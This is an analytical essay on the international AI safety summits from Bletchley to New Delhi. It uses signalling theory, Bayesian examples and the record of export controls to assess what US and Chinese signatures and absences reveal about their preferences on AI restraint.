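The US, the UK and several other countries set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley. China had no equivalent, and foreign observers kept asking which Chinese body was the counterpart. Just before the Paris summit, Beijing put forward the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The official list of side events in Paris called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*.

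CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state research academy for telecommunications, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The Chinese name calls it a "research network" and puts "development" before "safety", whereas the English name reverses the order. The Chinese order may just be habit, since Chinese policy documents usually mention development first. But DigiChina found that CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for foreigners.

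CnAISDA's stated job is to represent China in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. It began in Paris with an official side event on the theme "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", according to a news report by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2025). *Paris AI Summit* (Ap Dafydd, 2025) reported that many of the experts at a CnAISDA panel wanted international cooperation and transparency, and that one speaker, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, called governance at the global level "critical". Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged that CnAISDA had brought together leading experts but faced obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

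Individual institutes do the testing. Triolo considered the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable of them. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models, and the laboratory also studies how AI systems work internally. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's institute has developed tests for catastrophic and existential risks. Much of this technical work would be unnecessary if Beijing only wanted something to show to foreigners.

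China lacks an independent national evaluator. The Shanghai laboratory builds its own frontier models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to models from companies like Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The British and American institutes also began with voluntary access, so the missing legal power does not by itself show that China is less serious.

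Beijing's use of its existing powers is more telling. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required security assessments of generative AI that focus on prohibited and politically sensitive content. The state can therefore make companies check their models, but so far it has mostly had them check for things other than the ability to help build a weapon or escape human control.

### What would separate concern from influence

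China's signatures so far are poor evidence for choosing between the two explanations, because both predict them. Suppose an analyst initially thinks that concern and influence are equally likely to be China's main motive. She estimates a 95% chance that China would join a text like the Paris statement if it is mainly concerned, and a 90% chance if it mainly wants influence. When China joins, her confidence that concern is the main motive should rise from 50% to about 51%.

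A different text might commit governments to stop training any model that crosses an agreed danger threshold. Another country would host the signing, and the text would contain nothing about open source, export controls or developing countries. She might put the probability of China signing at 50% if Beijing is worried about the danger and 10% if it isn't. If China signed, her confidence that Beijing is worried should rise to 83%. If China declined, it should fall only to 36%, since a worried government might also stay out if it expected others to cheat. This is a realistic possibility, because Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the US would honour an agreement.

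None of the summits has produced such a text, so for now the best evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as talks between the two governments. At their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and by American accounts China sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. The talks stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the new round deal only with shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse, and leave out export controls. If Beijing sent engineers to talks on those terms and shared test results, that would be hard to explain as a search for technology. If it insisted on discussing chips first, the influence explanation would gain some support, but not much, because a government can fear a danger and still try to get something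 in return for helping to reduce it.

WAICO's first work programme will also be informative. If China uses the organisation to develop common tests for dangerous models, and accepts those tests for its own companies, it will be using some of its influence to promote safety. As of November 2026 there was little sign of this. According to Xinhua, Guo announced that China had been the first to ratify and said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

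Restricting its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would be the biggest sacrifice Beijing could make at home. These models are a large part of China's appeal to developing countries, and Xi recommitted to openness in his July speech. But press reports that month said the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. Arcesati could not tell whether they feared what the models might do or feared leaking know-how. The details of any restriction should help show which. If foreigners lose access while Chinese companies can use the same models freely, Beijing is probably protecting its technology. If Beijing stops developers from releasing a model to anyone, in China or abroad, until it has passed tests for dangerous capabilities, it is giving up sales and influence for safety.

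## The view that signatures reveal little because both put advantage first

Washington and Beijing may both have consistently preferred a unilateral lead to mutual restraint since 2023. On this view, they signed summit declarations because signing didn't constrain them, and declined when they disliked something else in the text. If so, commentators who see a turn away from safety at the Paris summit, or a Chinese commitment to shared rules, are inferring too much from the signatures.

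This view combines two claims. The first is that governments with quite different preferences would have signed much the same texts, so their signatures reveal little. The second is that the US and China both put advantage first. The first claim could be true even if both governments would much rather have mutual restraint, and it is much better supported than the second.

### Why costless statements reveal so little

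The standard economic theory of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, which can be as vague as it likes, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the more the receiver can learn.

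Suppose a government's concern about AI risk lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and that it always wants others to think it is 10 points more concerned than it is. Others know this, so they ignore any precise figure it gives. In the simplest version of the model, it can credibly convey only whether its concern is below or above 30. Others then guess 15 if the message is "low" and 65 if it is "high". A government at exactly 30 would like them to guess 40, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Governments below 30 do better with "low" and those above 30 with "high". But if the government wants to seem at least 25 points more concerned than it is, others learn nothing from any message.

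Most governments at an AI summit want to look responsible whatever they privately think, so they are strongly tempted to exaggerate. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), cheap talk can reveal everything if sender and receiver want the same thing, but reveals nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. The US and China are somewhere in between, since both would suffer from an AI catastrophe but each would gain if only the other slowed down.

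A statement is more convincing when someone who didn't mean it would have a lot to lose by making it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make their statements convincing like this. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands with a public commitment, so that voters at home will punish them if they back down. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, though Fearon conceded that this logic seems to fail in some real cases.

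Joining a summit declaration takes only some officials' time and does very little to bind a government. A promise binds a government only if somebody could catch the government breaking it, and it is hard to say what would break a promise to cooperate on AI safety. A promise to train no model above a certain size would be more binding, because a government could be caught training one.

A small cost may not make a signal credible either. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred in advance, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, participants found low-cost signals no more credible than costless ones when the costs were sunk costs, tied hands or installment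 costs, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. Only reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. If governments judge each other as Quek's participants judged signals, the slight embarrassment of ignoring a declaration adds nothing to its credibility.

### Governments choose agreements they can keep

Even binding treaties can reveal less than they seem to. By the 1990s many scholars had noticed that governments usually keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it switches to easier music. Governments also choose what they sign, so a good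 compliance record may only show that they chose easy treaties.

They proposed measuring how far an agreement makes a government depart from what it would have done anyway, which they called the agreement's depth. By this measure, some famous agreements were shallow. The interim agreement from the first US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles. But the US was not building any at the time, the Soviet Union could finish those it had started, and both could add missiles on submarines. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the early cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it. The later START agreement was deeper and cut nuclear warheads by about 40%, although Downs and colleagues were unsure how much of that cut was due to the agreement, since the Soviet Union collapsed around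 the same time.

They also modelled why deep agreements need enforcement. As an agreement requires more, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. In their example of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of retaliating for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of retaliating for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

None of the AI summit declarations has an enforcement mechanism, so governments could only have expected each other to keep shallow promises. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, written on the day of the Bletchley summit, Meyer (2023) found few firm commitments in the text and thought this was to be expected of a compromise between rivals.

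The declarations' shallowness is weak evidence about preferences. If Washington and Beijing had both been eager for mutual restraint, one of them might have pressed for stronger commitments. But a host that wanted as many signatories as possible also had reason to keep the commitments weak, whatever the two governments preferred.

### How much a signature should change an observer's mind

How much a signature reveals depends on how much more often one kind of government would sign than the other. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates.

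Suppose an observer thinks that, of 1,000 governments, 300 prefer mutual restraint to a unilateral lead and 700 prefer the lead. If 95% of the first group and 85% of the second sign a declaration that demands little, it gets 285 signatures from the first and 595 from the second, or 880 in all. The chance that a signatory prefers restraint is then 285 in 880, or about 32%, up from 30% before the signing.

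Only 120 governments decline, of which 15 prefer restraint and 105 prefer the lead. If a government declines, the chance that it prefers restraint falls to about 13%. Refusing to sign an easy text is therefore much more informative than signing it.

Suppose instead that the text is demanding, and 60% of the restraint-preferring governments join but only 10% of the others. That gives 180 signatures from the first group and 70 from the second, so the chance that a signatory prefers restraint is 72%, up from 30% before it signed. At these rates, it would take about 16 signatures on easy texts, each counted as independent evidence, to raise the observer's estimate as much as one signature on the demanding text. China's three summit signatures, counted as easy texts, would raise it only from 30% to about 37%.

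Governments also refuse to sign declarations that ask little of them, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the American and British refusals in Paris to the phrase "inclusive and sustainable". Suppose wording like this leads 50% of governments that prefer restraint to decline, and 60% of the others. Declining then lowers the chance that a government prefers restraint only to about 26%.

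| Text | Restraint-preferring governments that join | Lead-preferring governments that join | Chance of preferring restraint after joining | After declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | 32% | 13% |
| Demanding | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| Easy, with unpopular wording on another subject | 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |

An observer who knows only that the US declined to sign in Paris would put the probability at 13%, while one who also knows that it did so because of the wording would put it at 26%. So the reason for the refusal matters about as much as the refusal itself.

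The starting estimate matters even more. Someone who began at 60% instead of 30% would move only to about 63% after a signature on the easy text. Two people who disagreed about China before Bletchley should have disagreed almost as much afterwards, which may partly explain why people interpret the same short record so differently.

### What the two governments did around each summit

If the signatures reveal little, the two governments' actions at home and toward each other at the time are a better test of their preferences. Their actions in the weeks before Bletchley fit well with the view that both put advantage first.

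On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, the US expanded its controls on exports of AI chips, first issued a year earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, describes the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The bureau added a limit on "performance density" to stop chip makers from getting round the rules with new designs. It also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, to stop them from buying through foreign subsidiaries, and put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on a trade blacklist.

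Officials gave military reasons for the changes, saying that advanced AI could speed up military planning and help with electronic warfare, and that Beijing passes civilian technology to its armed forces. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes the chip controls as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI.

Then, on 30 October, Biden signed his executive order on AI. The order is better evidence of concern about safety than the Bletchley signature two days later, because it required something of American companies. *Costly signaling* (Daniels 2023) used it as an example of why governments need to send clear signals about AI. But companies could obey the order without slowing down, and it also directed officials to make it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the US. Within about two weeks, the Biden administration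 had tried to hold back China's AI industry, required American companies to report on safety, and joined a safety declaration with China.

China's support for its AI industry is harder to match to summit dates because it was continuous. In 2017 the government planned to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In May 2024, two days after the Seoul summit ended, China set up its third state-backed chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In August 2025, between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the government launched its "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through the economy. A few months before the Bletchley summit, Sacks (2023) wrote in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that both countries were investing heavily in new technologies, AI prominent among them, to gain a military advantage.

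Some of this spending was defensive. A government that cannot buy the best foreign chips has to make its own or do without, whether it wants to lead the world or only to avoid depending on a rival.

US export controls changed several times between 2023 and 2026, with no obvious relation to which declarations the US joined. The Biden administration joined every text it was offered and also issued the widest controls. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, four weeks before the Paris summit, required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) says the rule also covered the weights of closed AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Trump administration declined to join in Paris, and three months later announced that it would not enforce the rule.

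In January 2026, a month before joining the New Delhi declaration, the US made it easier to sell some chips to China. Officials had previously refused licences by default for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that they would now decide case by case, provided that the US had enough supply and the chips passed testing by a third party in the US. A government that wanted the largest possible technical lead would be unlikely to do this, but one that also valued sales, or wanted Chinese companies to keep relying on American chips, might.

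The US also used the New Delhi summit to promote its American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries American chips, cloud services and models. According to Brookings, the new measures included export finance and a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps to help countries use the technology. So the US delegation joined a declaration about sharing the benefits of AI while it was promoting sales of American AI.

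### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Physical export controls do not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in someone else's data centre. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

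The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is roughly equivalent to 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a company training frontier AI. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above that threshold had 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

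The timing shows that the administration felt little need to hold back for the sake of friendly talks with China. It issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The two leaders were warm in public but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

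The rule also affected allies. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which promises to protect sensitive AI technology. The rule, filed a day later, added licence requirements for chips sent to Singapore and four other countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Officials evidently did not see signing a non-binding text as a reason to trust a partner with chips, even when the US had promoted the text.

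But the Trump administration did not always put its technical lead ahead of relations with China. ABC News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. Together with the easing in January, this suggests that the administration would give up some of its lead for money or calm relations, but not that it would do so for safety.

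### Whether a government can want both

A government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint may still race, so the two governments were not necessarily being hypocritical when they signed texts about cooperation while racing each other.

A government that ranks mutual restraint first, a unilateral lead second, an unrestrained race third and falling behind last will still race if it expects its rival to race, because holding back alone would leave it behind. A government that ranks the lead first and mutual restraint second, with the other two unchanged, will also race. Two governments of the first kind are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and two of the second kind are in a prisoner's dilemma. The two kinds behave differently only when they are confident that their rival will hold back, in which case the first kind also holds back and the second takes the lead.

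Export controls and chip funds are expensive, but they are not much better than signatures at revealing whether a government prefers restraint or a lead. They show that it is willing to pay to avoid falling behind, which is true of both kinds of government. Suppose that, without any agreement on restraint, 80% of governments in the US position that prefer restraint would impose chip controls, as would 95% of those that prefer a lead. An observer who starts with a 30% estimate that a government prefers restraint should lower it only to about 27% after seeing the controls.

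Proponents of the view could reply that chip controls go beyond self-defence, because they hold China back and make it less willing to negotiate. This reply has some merit, since Beijing has objected to the controls in almost every forum, and a US government that badly wanted an agreement might have offered to relax them in return for limits on both sides. But the US might also think that China will agree to limits only once it is clearly behind, or that a comfortable lead would give American companies time to be careful. The controls could serve either advantage or safety, so they don't show which Washington was pursuing.

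Both governments have also cooperated while competing. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, China has been the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers since 2017. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both militaries can follow such a principle while building the best AI they can.

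A government can consistently pursue a lead in AI and sign a safety declaration, as long as the declaration does not limit that pursuit. The two governments' behaviour fits the claim that both put advantage first, but it fits almost as well with the claim that both would accept mutual restraint but do not trust each other to keep it. Better ways of checking compliance could make an agreement possible if the governments lack only trust, but would make them even less likely to sign if each prefers to win.

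### What words can still do

Some researchers think governments risk more by making public statements than the cheap-talk account allows. In October 2023 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on costly signals in AI. It classes policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public promises to test AI models as ways of "tying hands", because a government can lose face by going back on them. A summit signature would then be a modestly costly signal. The brief also lists costlier signals, such as licensing requirements for AI algorithms and a lasting system for tracking the chips in data centres.

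The summit record offers little evidence that governments face such consequences. Trump revoked Biden's testing requirement less than fifteen months after the US joined the Bletchley text, and no other government that had joined it seems to have penalized the US for doing so.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the US could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival, and explains why audience costs may be especially weak for advanced AI. If the advantage is large enough, breaking the promise could be worth far more than any lost reputation, so an aggressive government would willingly promise restraint and wait. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and one president's promise may reveal little about the next president.

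But Patell and Guest think a rival needs less reassurance if it is unsure whether the US could gain such an advantage or would abuse it, so a small increase in its confidence might be enough to avert a war. A weak signal can matter if the other side is close to changing its decision. For example, a government that needs 31% confidence to begin talks would do so if a signal raised its confidence from 30% to 32%, even though it had learned little.

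In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) also found that cheap talk between adversaries can change what they believe about each other's intentions. In Trager's model, a country that feels threatened can find new allies, build up its arms or attack first. A hostile statement is informative because it may provoke any of these responses, a risk that a friendly declaration doesn't carry. If the argument applies to AI, governments should pay more attention to each other's threats and refusals than to signatures on texts that nearly everyone joins.

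Another defence of the summits is that their texts start institutions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes Bletchley as the start of gradual consensus-building. Around the time of the Seoul summit, a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a draft of what is now the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on risks. At the summit, companies including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI promised to adopt safety frameworks. According to Brookings, the 2026 edition of the report covers ways to test for dangerous capabilities, as well as "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger.

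These are real achievements that would probably have been harder to arrange without the summits. But a text can be useful without revealing much about the governments that joined it. China's government did not join either Seoul text, yet a Chinese company made the safety promise there. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and costly signalling as two main ways in which institutions might influence states. Either would take more than signing a declaration. A government that lends experts to an institution for years, or accepts findings that embarrass its own companies, incurs something like Quek's installment costs.

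In Crawford and Sobel's theory, messages become more informative as preferences converge. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, need only signal which side each will take, because neither gains by lying. Governments likewise share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, and in knowing whom to call after an accident. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that the US and China both supported a UN resolution on AI in 2024, and recommends looking for more specific subjects on which they could work together. It would be a mistake to dismiss their statements on such subjects as uninformative.

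The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), could turn a shared interest into better evidence of their governments' preferences. Neither leader gave up much by agreeing to it, and a government that puts advantage first would still want to hear about the other side's accidents, but it would be less willing to report its own. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing told Washington within hours, Beijing would be giving its rival embarrassing and perhaps useful information, which a government that cared only about its lead would probably keep to itself.

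## Which absences were decisions

Refusing to sign an easy text reveals more about a government's preferences than signing it does, but a missing name is not always a refusal. New Zealand was missing from the Bletchley Declaration for almost a year, and Costa Rica and Guatemala were missing from the New Delhi list for three days. All three governments later joined, so their absences were not refusals.

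A government can also be missing from a declaration because the host didn't invite it, or because it was invited but sent nobody. Neither is strong evidence of what that government wants from AI. The guest list reflects the host's preferences, and a government may skip a summit because of a public holiday or a quarrel with the host.

US absences are easy to classify as decisions, because the US took part in all four summits and could have joined all five texts. China's absences are harder to classify, beginning with Bletchley, even though China joined the declaration there.

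### The second day at Bletchley

On the second day the UK published a statement on testing new AI models, with a list of governments that did not include China. This was a chair's statement, in which the host summarises what participants agreed, so it doesn't count among the five declarations. It matters here because the hosts of the Seoul summit reused the list.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists two parallel meetings for that day. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was to meet her foreign counterparts to agree next steps. The testing statement came from Sunak's meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants.

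When reporters asked Sunak that day why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, as Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had said the day before that some sessions were for "like-minded countries", so it might not be appropriate for China to join them.

According to the first reports, no Chinese representatives took part in the second day's talks. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that China's science ministry later said its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day. The ministry told reporters to ask the British why he had not appeared in public, and would not say why China had not agreed to the testing plan.

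These accounts are consistent if Wu was in Donelan's meeting. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) also distinguishes a ministers' meeting, held over both days with 28 countries, from a leaders' summit on the second day. But *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the University of Southampton, places Wu in the leaders' closed-door meetings, and Reuters seems to have understood the ministry that way too. The British government would not comment on which countries took part, so it remains uncertain which meetings he attended.

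Wherever Wu was, Sunak's answer suggests that the UK never offered China the testing statement. China was apparently party to the day's other statement, which commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, because the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) attributes it to all the countries represented at Bletchley. The British were apparently happy to include China in shared science but not in testing, possibly because the testing plan covered national security risks.

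### Two absences at Seoul

The day before the Seoul leaders' session, a South Korean presidential official explained why China was not invited. The hosts had discussed invitations "mainly among those who attended last year's summit" at Bletchley, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. China did attend the Bletchley summit, so the official must have meant the leaders' session on its second day.

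The guest lists suggest that China was outside the Seoul Declaration largely because of British choices in 2023 about who should sit with the leaders. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the declaration, refers back to the Bletchley testing statement and names the same ten countries and the EU. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts followed the same invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

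At the same briefing, the presidential office said that the participating countries were still negotiating the wording. China was not one of them. The hosts did not offer China the Seoul Declaration, so China's absence from the signatories shows nothing about its preferences, although Beijing might have refused to sign.

China did attend the ministers' session on 22 May. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as main participants. All of them except China joined the Ministerial Statement. Brazil and Ireland, which also joined at Bletchley but not at Seoul, are not on the Japanese list, so they may have stayed away. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials attended in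 person and took part in the discussions on safety.

China did not adopt the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement opens by naming its adopters, 27 countries and the EU, and China is not among them. A same-day report, Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024), also says that China had not signed. Some accounts get this wrong, including Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, which reports that Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements". This is a serious error for anyone studying the signatures, because it counts China's only likely refusal as support.

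Chinese officials do not seem to have explained the decision in public, and the hosts did not explain it either. There are several plausible reasons. The statement gave a central role to AI safety institutes, and China did not yet have one. The statement also built on priorities that the leaders had discussed the day before, in the session that excluded China, and Beijing may not have wanted to endorse the results. Or China may have objected to the plan to identify thresholds for severe risks. Only the last reason would be strong evidence about China's willingness to accept limits on AI.

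It is also not certain that China had the chance to join, because nobody involved has said publicly that the hosts offered it the text. They probably did, since Sunak's government had treated China's signature at Bletchley as a triumph over critics who said China would never sign, and it had little reason to turn down a second signature.

Even a small doubt of this kind weakens the evidence considerably. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 governments prefer mutual restraint. Suppose hosts offer an easy text to only 800 of the 1,000, chosen without regard to their preferences, and 96 of those decline. Then 296 names are missing, but about two-thirds of them belong to the 200 governments that nobody asked. A missing government now has a 24% chance of preferring restraint, compared with 13% for one that certainly declined and 30% for one about which the observer knows nothing.

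If we know that a government attended a summit, we can estimate the chance that it was offered the declaration to sign at well above 80%. The Japanese list of participants is therefore better evidence of whether China's missing signature was a decision than any number of press reports that China "did not sign".

### Zhipu AI's promise

The Chinese company Zhipu AI was among 16 companies that promised at the Seoul summit on 21 May to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary notes that it was the only Chinese company to do so, although the creators of the commitments had approached others. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, attended the ministers' session the next day but had not made the promise.

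Zhipu could make promises only about its own models and had no power to commit Chinese regulators to anything. The British press release makes it easy to read Zhipu's promise as China's, because it described the companies as coming from "the US, China, Middle East and Europe". But a start-up that sells to businesses has its own commercial reasons to appear on a list with Google and OpenAI. Similarly, the American companies' promises did not lapse when Donald Trump took office, but it would be odd to treat them as evidence of his preferences.

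The promise shows at most that Beijing did not stop a company from making it. That is slight evidence that the government had no strong objection to published safety frameworks, but it does not show whether the government would accept any duties of its own.

### Present in Paris, barely present in New Delhi

Of the missing US and Chinese signatures, only the US one in Paris is known for certain to have been a decision. Vance attended the summit, and his government objected to the declaration's wording.

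New Delhi raises the opposite problem, because China signed the declaration but hardly anyone from China attended. India had formally invited China, as the top civil servant at India's IT ministry confirmed in *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). But the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) described China as "all but absent", and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

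China nevertheless endorsed the declaration in time for its release. Malay Mail (2026) already named China among the countries behind the text when India issued it on 21 February, the day after the summit closed. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people had expected the text on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday. On the Friday, India's IT minister was predicting only "at least 70" signatories, but the first announced total was 88. Some governments may therefore have confirmed very late, though the minister may just have been cautious.

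The endorsement is good evidence that Beijing made a choice, since somebody with the authority to approve the text must have done so before or during the holiday.

China's endorsement is much weaker evidence that Beijing cared about the contents. Endorsing a text from a distance takes less effort than sending a vice premier, as China had done for Paris a year earlier. China also had reasons to endorse that had little to do with AI. Its relations with India had been improving, and the invitation was a sign of this. Staying off a list that included the US and nearly 90 others would also have been conspicuous.

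The near-absence of a Chinese delegation is even weaker evidence of China's preferences, since the holiday is enough to explain it. If China had also failed to endorse the declaration, commentators would probably have called it a snub to India, even though the reason could have been a closed office in Beijing.

### The record with only real choices

If we remove the text that China never had the chance to join and mark the doubtful case, the record differs from the one at the start.

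| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul Declaration | Joined | No choice |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Joined | Probably declined |
| Paris statement | Declined | Joined |
| New Delhi declaration | Joined | Joined, with almost no delegation |

The US could have joined five of the texts and China four, and each joined all but one. China probably refused only one of the two Seoul texts it is missing from, since it could not have joined the other, so Seoul is weaker evidence of a Chinese withdrawal than two absences suggest.

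Even these counts are generous. The US joined the two Seoul texts on consecutive days under the same president, and it would probably not have accepted one and refused the other. Counting them as a single decision leaves four for the US. Trump's administration made only two of those, one to join and one to refuse.

The two governments can be compared only on the four texts that both could probably have joined. Both joined the texts at Bletchley and New Delhi. They split over the Ministerial Statement, which only the US joined, and the Paris statement, which only China joined. On this record, neither government looks more willing to join than the other. But it is uncertain whether the hosts offered China the Ministerial Statement. If they didn't, China joined all three texts it was offered, and only the US refused one.

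## What each declaration asked of those who joined

The US and China split on two texts that have little in common. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the US but not China joined, governments planned to work out when the risks from an AI model would count as severe. In the Paris statement, which China but not the US joined, they set out to reduce inequalities, make AI sustainable and help start two new UN bodies. A government could easily support one text and not the other, whatever it thought about limits on frontier AI.

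### The five texts compared

| | Bletchley | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | No | Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons | No | No |
| Loss of human control | "Issues of control" | No | Models that evade human oversight | No | No |
| Thresholds or testing | Developers should test | Safety institutes should cooperate | Thresholds and outside evaluations | No | A shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
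| Role of the UN | Development goals only | One of several forums | Development goals and a resolution on weapons | A new panel and a new dialogue | Not mentioned |
| Inclusion and environment | Inclusion, help for developing countries | Gender diversity, environmental sustainability | Shared benefits, energy use | Main theme | Wider access, energy efficiency |
| The word "voluntary" | Never | Never | Never | Once | Ten times |

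At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The text on the UK government's page gives two possible causes: deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", meaning that a model does not do what people intended. Most of the responsibility falls on developers, who are supposed to test their systems and be open about how they plan to handle dangerous capabilities. Governments promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but qualified these promises with phrases like "as appropriate" and "national circumstances".

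The Seoul Declaration is mainly about institutions and mentions neither catastrophic harm nor loss of control. The leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and in an annex they expressed a "shared ambition" to link the institutes in a network. The institutes might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and design tests together.

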